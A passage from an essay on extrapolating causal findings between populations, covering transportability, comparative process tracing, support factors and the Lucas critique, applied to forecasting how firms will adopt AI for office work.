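The transport formula needs a source result at every value the target can take, a requirement called positivity. The bounds of Jalaldoust and colleagues don't remove this requirement, because their method assumes that every combination of values has some chance of occurring in the data. If an analyst doesn't restrict the form of a mechanism, its output at an unseen value could be anything.

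Suppose firms that automated 10%, 20% and 30% of their office work cut their costs by 2%, 4% and 6%. If automating more never raises costs, a firm that automates 80% saves at least 6%. If each further step also saves no more than the step before, it saves at most 16%, the figure on a straight line through the data. If savings instead accelerate, perhaps because the greatest expense is handing work back and forth between people and machines, it saves at least 16%. The three data points fit all of these curves, so people who disagree about the office question may agree on the whole historical record and differ only about the shape of the curve beyond it.

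A restriction on form can also determine how an effect depends on the baseline. In the software subsidy example, forecast adoption among the target's small firms was 14% if the difference carried over from the source, but 8% if the ratio did. Huitfeldt and colleagues favour the "counterfactual outcome state transition parameters" of *The choice of effect measure for binary outcomes* (2016). These are the probabilities that a treatment changes someone's outcome, given what the outcome would have been without it. Suppose the subsidy never stops a firm from adopting if it would have adopted anyway. In the source, the subsidy raised adoption from 10% to 20%, so it led 10 of every 90 firms that would not otherwise have adopted to adopt, or 1 in 9. If the same fraction applies in the target, where 4% adopt without the subsidy, adoption rises to 4 + 96/9, or about 14.7%.

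An ordinary selection diagram doesn't yield this result, and Huitfeldt and colleagues concluded that such diagrams may not help people think about why effects vary. Carlos Cinelli and Pearl replied on the forum LessWrong that the result depends on a constraint on the form of the outcome's function, which an analyst can simply add to the structural model. For the subsidy, the constraint could be

adopts = would adopt anyway OR (gets subsidy AND is responsive)

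If responsiveness is unrelated to whether a firm would adopt anyway, and equally common in both countries, then the two countries differ only in how many firms would adopt anyway, and the figure of 14.7% follows. Writing out the function also shows when the calculation fails. If firms with good credit are both more likely to adopt anyway and more responsive to a subsidy, the fraction of 1 in 9 depends on how many such firms there are and won't carry over to a country with a different number.

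The two sides seem to agree on the arithmetic. Cinelli and Pearl are right that the constraint belongs in the model, where others can see it and object. But Huitfeldt and colleagues also have a point, because a selection diagram by itself cannot represent some things forecasters often know, such as that a subsidy rarely deters anyone.

### New variables and arrows

Pearl and Bareinboim define selection diagrams for populations that share a causal diagram, but they relax this requirement in a footnote. The analyst can start from the target's diagram, including any new arrows, and then add the markers. For example, if an AI system trains its own users, the diagram gains an arrow from adoption to staff skill, and skill gets a marker because the process that determines it has changed. The do-calculus then works as before, but the diagram doesn't show how large the new effect is, so estimating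 it takes data from the target.

The footnote leaves out some harder cases. The source may have arrows that the target lacks, as when a system removes a step that used to slow firms down. A diagram drawn for the target would then omit a dependence that is present in the source data. Causation may also run in opposite directions in the source and the target. Perhaps firms used to buy software because they had reorganised, and will now reorganise because they have bought it. Combining the two diagrams would create a loop, which the theory doesn't allow. Both cases seem quite possible for AI, so the assumption of a shared diagram matters here.

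An analyst who can't measure a new factor can at least work out how important it would have to be. Asiaee, Pal and Huling (2026), in *Omitted-Variable Sensitivity Analysis for Generalizing Randomized Trials*, consider an unmeasured factor that changes the treatment effect linearly. If its influence is the same for everyone, the error from ignoring it, after adjusting for everything measured, is

error = (change in effect per unit of the factor) × (difference in the factor's average between target and source)

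In Khosrowi's class-size example, the error from ignoring teacher quality was 0.5 × 4 = 2 points.

For the subsidy, the transported effect was 14 percentage points. Suppose the effect is at most 20 points larger in firms that employ someone who can maintain the software, and the share of such firms differs by at most 0.3 between the countries. The true effect then lies within 20 × 0.3 = 6 points of the estimate, so between 8 and 20 points. The shares would have to differ by 0.7 to cancel the effect. Asiaee and colleagues also rescale these quantities so that analysts can compare a hidden factor with a measured one, for example to check whether a hidden factor as influential as the firm's industry would overturn the conclusion.

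That comparison is less reassuring for AI. Self-training software, for instance, would be absent from every source firm and perhaps present in every target firm. If so, the difference in averages is 1, the largest possible, and the error could be as large as the new feature's whole effect. That effect may not resemble the effect of any measured variable.

### New combinations of familiar parts

Some cases that look unprecedented combine parts that people have studied separately. In *Constructing external comparator groups via transportability in mean or in effect measure*, Ung, Wang and colleagues (2026) use two trials of psoriasis drugs. One trial compared etanercept with ustekinumab, and the other compared ustekinumab with a placebo. Adding the differences found in the two trials gives an estimate of etanercept against placebo, a comparison that neither trial made.

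This is valid only if, among patients with the same measured characteristics, the difference between ustekinumab and placebo is the same in both trial populations. The placebo trial must also include every type of patient found in the etanercept trial, the treatments must be the same in practice as well as in name, and taking part in a trial must not itself affect the outcome. If the trials had no drug in common, the analyst would have to assume that average outcomes carry over between the populations, which Ung and colleagues note is a stronger assumption than assuming that differences between treatments carry over.

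Analysts can also combine evidence about successive links in a causal chain. Suppose a new study finds that 90% of firms retrain their staff when the software comes with an AI tutor. In the retraining example, the probability of success was 0.6 with retraining and 0.2 without it. Together, these figures imply a success rate of 0.9 × 0.6 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.56 for firms with the tutor, even though nobody has yet recorded their outcomes. This estimate requires that the tutor affect success only through retraining, and that retraining with the tutor be as effective as the courses in the original trial. As before, retraining and success must have no hidden common cause, and both links must hold in the target.

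Parts that act at the same time are harder to combine, because each may change the effect of the other. Suppose 20% of firms adopt an ordinary office tool, 30% adopt one that is cheap, and 35% adopt one that requires no reorganisation. For a tool with both advantages, adding the gains gives 45% and multiplying the ratios gives 52.5%. But a firm held back by both obstacles will adopt only if both are removed. If this is true of every firm that neither advantage wins over alone, adoption reaches 100%. If instead the firms won over by a low price would also be won over by avoiding reorganisation, adoption might be only 35%.

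A record of technologies that each removed one obstacle can't narrow this range, however many it covers, but surveys of firms that turned those technologies down might. If only a tenth of all firms had been held back by both price and reorganisation, the top of the range would fall from 100% to 55%.

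## Comparing mechanisms stage by stage

Every method described so far assumes that some mechanism is the same, or nearly the same, in the source and the target. Researchers can look for evidence of this by comparing the mechanism's steps in both populations, but that can lead them into the extrapolator's circle.

### The extrapolator's circle

Khosrowi illustrates this circle with a cause X that affects an outcome Y through one intermediate step, X → Z → Y. Suppose researchers have established the whole chain in the source. To confirm that it also operates in the target, they have to learn that X affects Z and that Z affects Y there. But knowing both would already give them good reason to think that X affects Y in the target, so the source study would add nothing.

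In his book, Steel asks how researchers could know that two populations are relevantly alike "without already knowing the causal relationship in the target" (quoted in Howick, Glasziou and Aronson, 2013, *Problems with using mechanisms to solve the problem of extrapolation*). To avoid this circularity, a method must rely on facts about the target that settle the effect only when combined with the source finding. If those facts settled the effect alone, the source finding would be redundant. Khosrowi notes that a source finding is almost redundant if even large changes in it would barely alter the forecast.

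A method of extrapolation must work even when the source and target differ in some relevant ways, as they nearly always do. *Models and mechanisms* treats this as one of two basic challenges in extrapolating from animals to people, and proposes **comparative process tracing** as an answer to both.

### Steel's procedure

Researchers first learn the mechanism in the source. They can do this by process tracing, which means working out what traces each step would leave and then looking for them. Next they compare the source and target, but only at the stages where the two are likely to differ in a way that affects the outcome. They identify these stages from knowledge of related cases. For example, if a liver enzyme has worked the same way in every mammal studied, toxicologists might assume that it works that way in humans too, and concentrate on enzymes that vary.

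Steel adds a shortcut that can reduce the work further. Take a chain with four intermediate stages:

exposure → A → B → C → D → disease

Suppose that differences are likely at B and D. Researchers can then compare the populations at D alone, without studying A, B or C in the target. If exposure changes D in much the same way in both populations, any difference at B can't have mattered much, because the effect of exposure still reached D. Researchers do have to assume that the last step, from D to the disease, works alike in both populations. They assume this because that step wasn't on the list of likely differences.

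The shortcut depends on two conditions. Every path from the exposure to the disease must pass through D, and differences at earlier stages must produce recognisable differences at D. A test that shows only whether a substance is present at D, for instance, would miss a difference at B that changes how much of it forms. Pérez-González and Iranzo (2021), in *Assessing the role of evidence of mechanisms in causal extrapolation*, think researchers can seldom confirm these conditions.

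The first condition looks doubtful for the office question. If an AI system can take over a whole task as it stands, costs could fall in firms that haven't reorganised. Comparing past and future firms at the reorganisation stage is justified only if office technology cuts a firm's costs only after the firm reorganises.

### Rats, mice and aflatoxin

Steel's main example is aflatoxin B1, a potent mould poison that caused cancer in rats but not in mice. People exposed to it had more liver cancer than others, but many also had hepatitis B, which is itself a major cause of liver cancer. Animal experiments couldn't show whether the poison caused the human cancers, because rats and mice responded so differently. A standard strain of laboratory mice developed no tumours even at 150,000 parts per billion, according to the review *Species Differences in the Biotransformation of Aflatoxin B1* (Eaton,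 Williams and Coulombe, 2025).

A rule of thumb about how often species agree doesn't help a toxicologist much when two species give different results, because it doesn't show which one better predicts the human response. Gold, Manley and Ames (1992), in *Extrapolation of Carcinogenicity Between Species*, found that a chemical that causes cancer in one rodent species also does so in a second about 75% of the time. A National Academies report cites a suggestion that agreement between rodents and humans may be no better than agreement between rats and mice.

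The liver processes aflatoxin in two phases. In phase I, enzymes turn it into an epoxide, an unstable molecule that attaches to DNA and causes mutations. In phase II, other enzymes can bind the epoxide to glutathione before it does any damage. Eaton and colleagues report that mouse liver makes the epoxide nearly twice as fast as rat liver, so low production doesn't explain why mice escaped cancer. The important difference is in phase II, where mouse liver was about 50 times as active as rat liver. Mice bred without the gene for the main phase II enzyme had 112 times as much aflatoxin attached to their DNA as ordinary mice.

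Human liver samples showed little or no phase II activity against the epoxide, so at this stage humans resemble rats rather than mice. In the passage that Howick and colleagues quote, Steel adds that aflatoxin causes the same kind of mutation in rats as in human cells in the laboratory. He concludes that rats are a better model for humans than mice are.

That supports the claim that aflatoxin can cause liver cancer in people, but it doesn't show how much cancer it causes. According to Eaton and colleagues, human liver forms the epoxide at about a third of the rate in rats, which would make people less vulnerable, but it removes the epoxide at an even smaller fraction of the rat rate, which would make them more vulnerable. Phase II activity varied 58-fold among 14 human livers. The review also concludes that the dose matters, because one human enzyme forms nearly all the epoxide at the low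 concentrations that come from food, while a different enzyme takes over at the high concentrations common in laboratory work. Another review, *Aflatoxin B1* (2026), reports that rat liver cells end up with more DNA damage than human or mouse cells, yet it classes humans as highly susceptible and rats as intermediate.

*Comparative process tracing* (Russo 2009) explains that Steel's formal result has the same limit. If all the routes from cause to outcome in the source push in the same direction, and at least some members of the target have the mechanism intact, then the cause raises the outcome in the target too, but the result does not establish by how much. For example, suppose a chemical raises the risk of a disease by 20 percentage points in anyone whose mechanism is intact. The average rise is 20 points if everyone has the mechanism intact and 0.2 points if one person in a hundred does,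 and Steel's result applies equally to both populations.

The equivalent conclusion for the office question would be that capable AI leads some firms to use it for most of their office work. Few would dispute that, but people disagree about how many firms will do so and how soon.

### Objections and replies

In a 2010 review of Steel's book, Julian Reiss questioned whether the aflatoxin research had escaped the circle. Howick and colleagues similarly object that researchers had to study human tissue to show that human metabolism resembles that of rats, and that this made the rat studies redundant.

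Williamson (2019), in *Establishing causal claims in medicine*, replies that evidence can show that two mechanisms are similar without being strong enough to establish the effect in the target. This seems right for aflatoxin. Liver samples can show that the epoxide forms and that the body removes little of it, but researchers needed live rats to show that an animal with this chemistry gets tumours. Howick and colleagues point out that the human study of phase II used blood samples and didn't measure clinical outcomes, which suggests that the rats were still needed. The studies of exposed people are a better reason to doubt how much the rats contributed. Khosrowi reports that they found a link between aflatoxin and liver cancer even after allowing for hepatitis B, so researchers already had part of the answer from the target.

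The circle is one of four problems that Howick and colleagues raise. Another is that knowledge of mechanisms is usually incomplete. In their main example, doctors expected certain drugs to save the lives of people who had had a heart attack, because the drugs reduced extra heartbeats, which seemed to lead to sudden death. The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial, which had 1,827 patients by Howick and colleagues' count, compared the drugs with a placebo. Ten months later the investigators stopped the drugs because too many patients were dying. Of the patients who took encainide or flecainide, two of the drugs, 4.5% had died of arrhythmia or cardiac arrest, compared with 1.2% of those on the placebo. The drugs had set off a second mechanism that nobody suspected and that bypassed extra heartbeats, the stage doctors were watching.

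The trial doesn't quite test Steel's method, which starts from an effect already demonstrated in some source population, because nobody had shown that these drugs prevented deaths anywhere. But forecasters who reason forward from what AI systems can do are often in the same position as those doctors. They have a plausible chain of steps, but nobody has observed the whole chain in any one case.

The other two problems arise after researchers have identified a mechanism. A mechanism found in the laboratory may not work the same way outside it. In laboratory tests, the herbal remedy St John's wort makes certain drug-processing enzymes more active, and those enzymes break down many steroids. Yet a clinical study suggested that it didn't lower patients' levels of androgenic steroids. Mechanisms can also behave paradoxically. Drugs for epilepsy sometimes cause seizures, and antidepressants sometimes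 worsen depression.

Williamson answers these objections using the Russo-Williamson thesis, which he and Federica Russo set out in 2007. According to the thesis, researchers normally need to show two things to establish a causal claim in medicine: that the cause and effect are correlated, and that some mechanism can account for the correlation. On this view, evidence of mechanisms complements population studies. A clinical trial can reveal a paradoxical effect or an unsuspected second mechanism, and knowledge of the mechanism helps explain the result. Laboratory results can fail to hold elsewhere, but Williamson notes that the results of clinical trials with strict entry criteria can too.

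The thesis also gives an account of extrapolation. If researchers have established the effect in the source and have good evidence that the target's mechanism is similar, the source finding supports the claim that cause and effect are correlated in the target. The International Agency for Research on Cancer reasoned this way when it classed benzo[a]pyrene as a human carcinogen. It had no studies that measured both people's exposure and their cancers, but it had excellent animal studies and excellent evidence that the human mechanism was similar. Similar reasoning blocked the inference to humans for d-limonene, a compound in citrus oils, because it caused cancer in male rats through a protein that only male rats have.

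Incomplete knowledge is less of an obstacle on this account, because researchers can sometimes show that mechanisms are similar without knowing their details. Williamson mentions reasoning from evolutionary relationships and checking whether an effect appears across many different species. He also discusses a case from the philosopher Francesco Guala, in which economists applied laboratory findings to auctions of oil leases in the Gulf of Mexico. They could leave large parts of the mechanism unexamined if they had good reason to think those parts were alike in both settings. These methods look weaker for technology. Electric motors and AI systems have no common ancestor that would suggest firms will respond to them alike, and arguing that the same pattern appeared with many earlier technologies comes close to the simple induction that Steel wanted to improve on.

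Pérez-González and Iranzo reject the claim that mechanism evidence is indispensable, and argue that it is much more reliable for blocking an extrapolation than for justifying one. A single relevant difference is enough to block an extrapolation. To justify one, researchers have to check most of the stages where a difference is likely and rule out masking, in which another mechanism in the target cancels the effect. For example, extra exercise makes soldiers on fixed rations lose weight, but people who can eat what they like may get hungrier and put the weight back on. The target might also lack a support factor, a condition without which the cause doesn't work. Population studies in the target would reveal such problems, but researchers usually extrapolate because they don't have those studies. Steel himself found no example from the social sciences in which similar mechanisms had justified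 an extrapolation.

The asymmetry seems real, but even a blocked extrapolation can be misread. By 1982 researchers had shown that DEHP, a chemical used to soften plastics, causes cancer in animals. In 2000 the cancer agency lowered its rating of the risk to humans because new evidence suggested that the liver tumours in rats and mice arose through a process that doesn't matter in people. It raised the rating again in 2011, after researchers found other pathways, some of which do matter in people. The difference identified in 2000 was a reason not to extrapolate from the liver tumours to humans through that process, but not evidence that the chemical was safe. Similarly, a forecaster who finds that AI needs no equivalent of petrol stations has a reason not to use the motor car's adoption lag, but doesn't yet know whether AI will spread faster.

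### Attributive and predictive extrapolation

Khosrowi thinks comparative process tracing worked for aflatoxin partly because people had already been exposed to it. The suspected cause and effect had both occurred in the target, and researchers wanted to know whether one had caused the other. He calls this **attributive extrapolation**. In **predictive extrapolation**, neither the cause nor the effect has occurred in the target yet, and researchers want to know what would happen if someone introduced the cause.

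His example is a programme that gives out free bed nets treated with insecticide. In the source, the nets reduced malaria, but only where people installed them properly:

nets given out → nets properly installed → fewer infections

In a target where some households had received nets, researchers could check each link by seeing whether those households were more likely to have an installed net and whether people with installed nets were less likely to catch malaria. If nobody has ever given out nets there, no household has a net, installed or not, so researchers have no groups to compare.

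Suppose two villages are about to receive bed nets. People in the first would hang them over their beds, while people in the second would use them for fishing. The nets would cut infections only in the first village, but the villages' health records could be identical until the nets arrive.

The office question is predictive because no firm has yet had AI systems of the kind it describes long enough for us to observe the result. Ordinary business statistics record the number and size of firms and their spending on office staff. We can't tell from them whether managers would hand a whole department's work to an AI system, just as we can't tell from the malaria records what people would do with a net.

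Researchers may be able to use an earlier change in the target that resembles the new one. For instance, many firms have outsourced payroll or bookkeeping to contractors, and a forecaster could study how long that took and what delayed it. Khosrowi warns that this requires assuming that the same mechanism governs both changes and that the new change won't alter it. Those assumptions are about as hard to support as the ones they replace. For example, a manager may trust a contractor because the contractor is liable for mistakes, but may not trust an AI system in the same way.

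### Partial remedies

One remedy is to test parts of the mechanism separately. Researchers can't observe the effect of bed nets in a village that has none, but Khosrowi suggests that they could catch mosquitoes there and check whether the insecticide kills them. Toxicologists have a more systematic version, the parallelogram approach of the late 1970s. Sutter (1995) describes it as a way to learn about damage that is hard to measure directly. Suppose a chemical does 10 units of damage in rat cells, 40 in live rats and 5 in human cells. If the ratio of damage in the live animal to damage in cells is the same in both species, the chemical would do 20 units of damage in people.

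The result is only as accurate as the assumption about the ratio, and the St John's wort case shows that the rest of the body can undo an effect seen in a dish. Some parts are also hard to isolate. Researchers can test an insecticide on mosquitoes, but to test whether people will hang up nets, they more or less have to give people nets. Likewise, a developer can measure how accurately an AI system processes a firm's invoices, but that does not show whether managers will rely on the system or keep the old process running beside it.

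Researchers can also introduce the cause on a small scale. For treatments whose mechanisms are poorly understood, Howick and colleagues suggest introducing the treatment slowly and making changes in response to what doctors observe. Khosrowi points out that giving out nets in part of the target brings back the circle, because the trial measures the effect directly and the source becomes unnecessary. A forecaster needn't mind that, since direct evidence is better than an extrapolation. A more serious problem is that the first cases may not represent the rest. Today's data on AI adoption come from such early cases, and they probably overrepresent enthusiastic firms, most of which use AI for only a small part of their work. A small trial also can't show what happens when all of a firm's competitors have the same system. If the forecaster waits until the early cases are typical, much of what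 the forecast was supposed to predict will already have happened.

The remaining option is to ask people who know the target. Villagers who need fishing nets may say so. Khosrowi argues that people can sometimes reliably report what they would do when the outcome depends mainly on their own decisions. Local experts may also know how social norms would affect a programme. This evidence largely avoids the circle, because researchers can collect it without introducing the nets and could hardly work out from the answers alone how many infections the nets would prevent.

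But people may overestimate how faithfully they would follow instructions, or give whatever answer is most likely to get them free nets. They are also poor judges of effects that don't depend on their choices, such as whether treating children for worms would improve their school results. Researchers can reduce these problems by using several sources, asking people about their neighbours' behaviour as well as their own, and removing incentives to mislead. Executives asked about AI may also shape their answers to impress investors or reassure staff.

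Khosrowi proposes using testimony to support the assumption that a mechanism works the same way in both populations. He would then calculate the size of the effect by reweighting the source results, not from the testimony itself. For the office question, managers might say that they would reorganise only after a competitor had done so. A forecaster would then have a reason to add an arrow from competitors' adoption to a firm's own reorganisation, but would still need data from past technologies to estimate its strength. The forecaster would also have to assume that firms respond to competitors who use AI as they did to competitors who used those technologies.

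## Support factors, level of description and stability

A forecaster who expects firms to respond to AI as they responded to earlier technologies is assuming several things at once, and it helps to separate them. The philosopher Nancy Cartwright (2012), in *Will This Policy Work for You?*, argues that a randomised trial can show that a policy works somewhere, while the people who use the result want to know whether it will work for them. Getting from one claim to the other takes four things:

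- a causal principle that holds in both the source and the target
- the **support factors** that the cause needs
- a description of the cause at a level of abstraction that fits both places
- an unbroken path of steps from the cause to the effect

If any of these is missing, the trial doesn't support the forecast, however well the researchers ran it.

### What an average effect depends on

Mexico's Progresa programme paid mothers on condition that they attended prenatal care, had their children's nutrition monitored and sent them to school. About thirty countries adopted similar schemes. Cartwright reports that Santiago Levy, who created Progresa, thinks such schemes are bound to fail in many of the places that want one, in some cases because the clinics people would have to visit don't exist.

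Cartwright represents support factors with an equation:

Y(u) = α(u) + β(u)X(u) + W(u)

Here u is one person or firm, Y the outcome, X the policy, α a starting level and W the combined contribution of causes that act separately from X. The coefficient β is the amount that u gains from one unit of X, and it depends on u's support factors. Suppose a trial randomly gives some participants x and the others x′. On average α, β and W are then the same in both groups, and the average outcomes differ by

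⟨β⟩(x − x′)

where ⟨β⟩ is the average of β among the participants. Cartwright concludes that the average effect will be the same in another population only if every combination of support factors is equally common there. Otherwise a match is an accident.

An average effect can differ between two populations even if each support factor is equally common in both. Suppose a piece of office software saves a firm £20,000 a year if it has both digital records and a technician, and nothing otherwise. In the source population, half of the firms have both and half have neither, so the average saving is £10,000. In the target population, half have only digital records and half have only a technician, so the average saving is zero. A survey that measured each factor separately would show no difference between the populations.

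Expanding a policy can also change W. Trials in Tennessee found that smaller classes improved reading scores, but when California cut its class sizes almost in half, scores hardly improved. The usual explanation, which Cartwright gives in *Predicting 'It Will Work for Us'*, is that the state needed twice as many teachers and classrooms within a year and had to accept worse ones. On this account, smaller classes still helped, but poorer teaching cancelled the gain. A trial in a limited number of schools would not normally cause such a shortage. Similarly, a firm that adopts AI early can hire the few people who know how to install it, but most firms couldn't if they all tried at once.

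### The nutrition programmes

Cartwright's main example begins with a World Bank project that started in the Indian state of Tamil Nadu in 1980. The project weighed young children every month, taught mothers about nutrition, and gave extra food for a short time to children who were severely malnourished or growing too slowly. Malnutrition fell, and the World Bank's *Impact Evaluation Report India Tamil Nadu Integrated Nutrition Project* (1994) attributed between half and three quarters of the fall in the project areas to this project and other nutrition programmes operating there.

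The Bank then used the same design in Bangladesh. A 1985 Bank study had attributed malnutrition there mainly to poverty, but the new project, like the Indian one, relied mostly on teaching mothers. It aimed to cut severe malnutrition among children under two by 40%. The World Bank's *Project Performance Assessment Report Bangladesh Integrated Nutrition Project* (2005) reports that in 2002 the charity Save the Children found severe malnutrition in 11% of children in project areas and 12% elsewhere. In the Bank's comparison with matched areas, the difference was only 0.2 percentage points by the end.

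The project's monitoring data had shown large improvements. But White (2009), in *Theory-Based Impact Evaluation*, explains that nutrition was improving across the country because rice yields and incomes were rising and rice was getting cheaper.

Mothers in the project areas learned more about nutrition. To explain why this helped so little, Cartwright looks for a principle that the two countries might have shared. The planners seem to have assumed, roughly, that children will be better nourished if their mothers know more about nutrition and the project supplies food. In Bangladesh, however, the project's food often wasn't extra, because families gave it to a child in place of a meal and passed the child's usual share to someone else. A principle about *extra* food could still be true in both countries.

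Mothers were also often the wrong people to teach. White points out that men do the shopping in rural Bangladesh, and that when a woman lives with her mother-in-law, the mother-in-law runs the women's side of the household. One group of women told investigators that they might follow the advice once their mothers-in-law had died. Cartwright therefore leaves mothers out of the final version of the principle, which is that teaching people about nutrition helps a child if those people give the child extra food, control what the family buys and who eats it, and put the child's interests first.

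The principle "educate mothers" worked in Tamil Nadu but failed in Bangladesh, and nobody found out whether "educate whoever controls the food" would have worked in both, as it might have. The national programme that followed reportedly made more effort to reach other family members, but White says that it was badly run and closed early, and the planned study of its impact never took place.

The evidence that mothers-in-law were the main problem is fairly weak. White also prepared the Bank's 2005 report, which mentions husbands and mothers-in-law but gives two other main reasons for the poor results. One is that the project trained its local workers badly. Investigators showed ten of them a chart of a child who was growing adequately, and none recognised that the growth was adequate. About 70% of the children who qualified for food didn't get any. The other is that mothers lacked money and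 time. In project areas, 94% of women knew they should avoid hard work during pregnancy, but only 53% did.

Even the diversion of food may have depended more on management than on family customs. In Tamil Nadu children ate at the project's centres, and the 1994 evaluation suggested that little food was diverted. In Bangladesh at least a quarter of the children who received food ate it at home, which the design didn't allow.

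It is also uncertain how different the two outcomes were. The Tamil Nadu evaluation had no proper control areas, and White notes that nobody has tested that project by modern standards. In *Responses to*, a reply to a critical study of the Bangladesh project, Levinson and Rohde (2005) say that the study used flawed data and was biased. Cartwright's argument doesn't depend on settling this. Each proposed explanation, from untrained workers to mothers-in-law, involves a condition that "teach mothers and supply food" leaves out.

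### Choosing a level of description

Many descriptions are more abstract than "educate mothers", and they don't all lead to the same policy. In *Evidence-Based Policy*, a review of a book by Cartwright and Jeremy Hardie, Weinberger (2014) compares "educate the person in power" with "educate the person who supervises the child". If mothers in Tamil Nadu had both roles, the two principles fit the Indian results equally well, but in Bangladesh different people may have those roles. Studying Tamil Nadu alone wouldn't show which principle to use. In *Evidence, External Validity and Explanatory Relevance*, Cartwright admits she has no general method for finding the right level and says only that it takes both theory and local knowledge.

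The same choice arises with historical analogies for AI. Suppose factories gained most from electric motors after being rebuilt around them. Stated this specifically, the finding can't be applied to an insurance office. A common alternative is to call both electricity and AI general-purpose technologies, which many industries use and which prompt further inventions. But people also use that label for the internet, which spread far faster than electricity, so the label is very little help in predicting how long AI will take to spread.

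An intermediate description might be "a technology spreads slowly if firms must replace expensive, long-lasting assets before they can use it well". This covers factory buildings and could also cover an insurer's old software. But "a technology spreads slowly if staff need new skills" might fit the history of electric motors just as well, and it leads to a different forecast for an AI system that needs no new skills but doesn't work with the old software.

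To choose between them, a forecaster needs past technologies that required new equipment but few new skills, or the reverse. Weinberger suggests instead measuring how much of a cause's effect in the source passes through each intermediate step. For electric motors, that would mean finding out how much of the gain came from new factory layouts and how much from better-trained workers.

The forecaster also has to decide in advance what counts as an instance of the abstract term. Cartwright criticises the economist Gary Becker on this point. Becker explained crime, family life and much else by assuming that people maximise their utility, but if utility can be anything from money to the pleasure of watching a spouse consume, no behaviour could prove the theory wrong. "Reorganisation" can become just as broad. If it covers everything from a new building to a new password policy, a forecaster can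 attribute any delay to it afterwards but can't use it to predict one.

An unsuitable description can also hide a break in the path from cause to effect. Cartwright imagines British social workers pressing fathers to attend parenting classes. It may be true everywhere that better-informed parents help their children and that humiliated people become aggressive. But being made to attend a class would humiliate fathers only in some communities, so the policy would risk making them aggressive only there. An AI system that records how employees do their jobs could have a similarly mixed effect. Staff at a growing firm might welcome the help, while staff at a shrinking one might see it as preparation for redundancies and obstruct it.

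### What an analogy needs

Arguments from historical analogy often consist of a list of similarities. Mary Hesse argued in *Models and Analogies in Science* (1963) that the shared features must also be causally connected, in the source, to the feature the analogy predicts, and that the target must not be known to differ in any way essential to that connection. Paul Bartha's *By Parallel Reasoning* (2010) develops this into a more general theory. Bartha requires a "prior association", an explicit connection within the source between the known similarities and the predicted feature, and no strong reason to think that the same kind of connection couldn't hold in the target. The connection may be logical in some analogies, such as those in mathematics, but it has to be causal in a forecast of adoption.

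Electricity's history is evidence about how fast AI will spread only if what delayed electricity also applies to AI. If factories were slow to benefit from electricity because rebuilding them took years, a prediction that AI will spread slowly depends on whether AI also requires firms to rebuild something. Both technologies reach customers through a network, have uses in most industries and attracted heavy investment, but on this explanation none of these similarities caused the delay, so they don't support the prediction, and neither would more similarities of the same kind.

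Researchers make a related mistake when they describe where a trial's results apply. Moving to Opportunity was an American experiment on families who moved out of poor neighbourhoods. A paper on it warned against extending the results to families who differed in their housing, surroundings or motives for moving. Cartwright calls this list a "potpourri" because it describes the participants without identifying which of their characteristics determined whether moving helped.

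Bartha's conditions establish only that a conclusion is plausible enough to take seriously, not how probable it is. A forecaster who finds the right causal link in the history of electricity has a reason to consider a long delay for AI but still has to judge how strong that link will be.

### Principles that fail when people act on them

A principle that has held for a long time can fail when someone changes the conditions that sustained it. Cartwright and Efstathiou, in *Hunting Causes and Using Them*, take an example from John Stuart Mill. In Mill's day many people believed in a lawlike connection between being a woman and being a poor leader. Even if that connection had held for centuries while other influences on leadership varied, it would still have depended on how society brought girls up and what it let women do, and it changed when those things changed. A long record shows that a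 relation survived the changes that occurred during that period, but those may not include the change that matters now.

The best-known version of this problem in economics is the **Lucas critique**, which Robert Lucas published in 1976. Lucas argued that people's decisions depend partly on what they expect the government to do. When the government changes its policy, people change how they decide, and equations estimated under the old policy no longer predict their decisions accurately.

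The standard example is inflation and unemployment. In data up to the 1960s, years of high inflation tended to be years of low unemployment, and many economists concluded that a government could buy lower unemployment by accepting more inflation. Milton Friedman and Edmund Phelps argued that the relation depended on what people expected. With invented numbers, suppose that

unemployment = 5 − 0.5 × (inflation − expected inflation)

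where everything is in percent. If people expect 2% inflation and get 2%, unemployment is 5%. If the government pushes inflation up to 6% while people still expect 2%, unemployment falls to 3%. Workers have already agreed their wages, prices rise faster than anyone planned for, and labour becomes cheap enough for firms to hire more. But once workers expect 6%, they ask for wages to match and unemployment goes back to 5%, now with higher inflation. A researcher who had data only from years when people expected 2% would have found a reliable trade-off, with nothing to suggest that it would disappear when a government tried to use it. In the 1970s inflation and unemployment were both high in the United States.

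Estimates of how firms respond to falling prices could fail for the same reason. Past buyers of office machines may have expected next year's model to be only a little better. A firm that expects next year's AI system to be far better might wait, even if today's is already worth the price.

Steel describes a wider class of cases, which he calls **structure-altering interventions**. These change the causal relations that people relied on to predict their effects. In the Malaysian village that switched to two rice crops a year, a larger harvest had until then meant more paid work for poorer villagers:

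more rice → more field work → more wages

The combine harvesters removed the first arrow from the causal diagram. The do(x) operation leaves every other mechanism unchanged, so it does not represent this change. Even a perfect estimate of how harvests affected wages under single cropping would therefore have given the wrong forecast for double cropping.

AI could change how adoption works in a similar way. How fast past technologies spread depended heavily on how fast existing firms changed. If AI lets five people start a business that can compete with a company of five hundred, new firms may replace slow ones, and reluctant managers at established firms would delay adoption less than they used to.

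### Whether deeper parameters stay fixed

Lucas and his followers proposed building structural models from preferences, technology and resources, which they expected to stay the same when policy changed. In the inflation example, workers want the same purchasing power throughout, and only the wage they ask for changes. A model that includes this aim can be used to predict the wage they will ask for under a new policy.

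The approach can also handle the village, at least in principle. Suppose that harvesting a field by hand costs 100 and renting a combine costs 120. With one crop a year, a landowner who wants to keep costs down hires people. With two crops, harvesting by hand delays the second planting and loses another 40, so the landowner rents the combine. The landowner's aim and both prices have not changed. The model would have predicted the switch if its builder had known that combines were available and what a delay would cost.

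Economists disagree about how many parameters are stable. Some have studied how many vendors turn up to work at baseball stadiums when a large crowd promises higher earnings. This could reveal how workers in general respond to a temporary rise in pay, if workers share a single response. Cartwright objects that a study can measure such a parameter but can't show that it exists. Mervyn King, then governor of the Bank of England, said in 2010 that economics probably has few parameters deep enough to be stable.

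The method of Lucas and Thomas Sargent also has a consistency problem. Grossman, in *Counterfactuals, Forecasts, and Choice-Theoretic Modelling of Policy*, cites work by Cooley, LeRoy and Raymon showing that the method is open to Lucas's own critique. Roughly, if people have as much foresight as the models assume, they already know that policy may change, and that knowledge has affected the data economists use to estimate the parameters. *All New Classical Models Are Subject to the Lucas Critique* (2015) explains that people in these models correctly anticipate future prices. That assumption seems particularly doubtful for firms deciding whether to buy a new kind of AI system.

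The most serious difficulty for the office question is that technology is on the list of things that are supposed to stay fixed. Managers will presumably still prefer lower costs, but that preference is compatible with almost any adoption date. The date depends much more on what it costs to reorganise a firm and how easily machines can replace office staff, and AI may change both.

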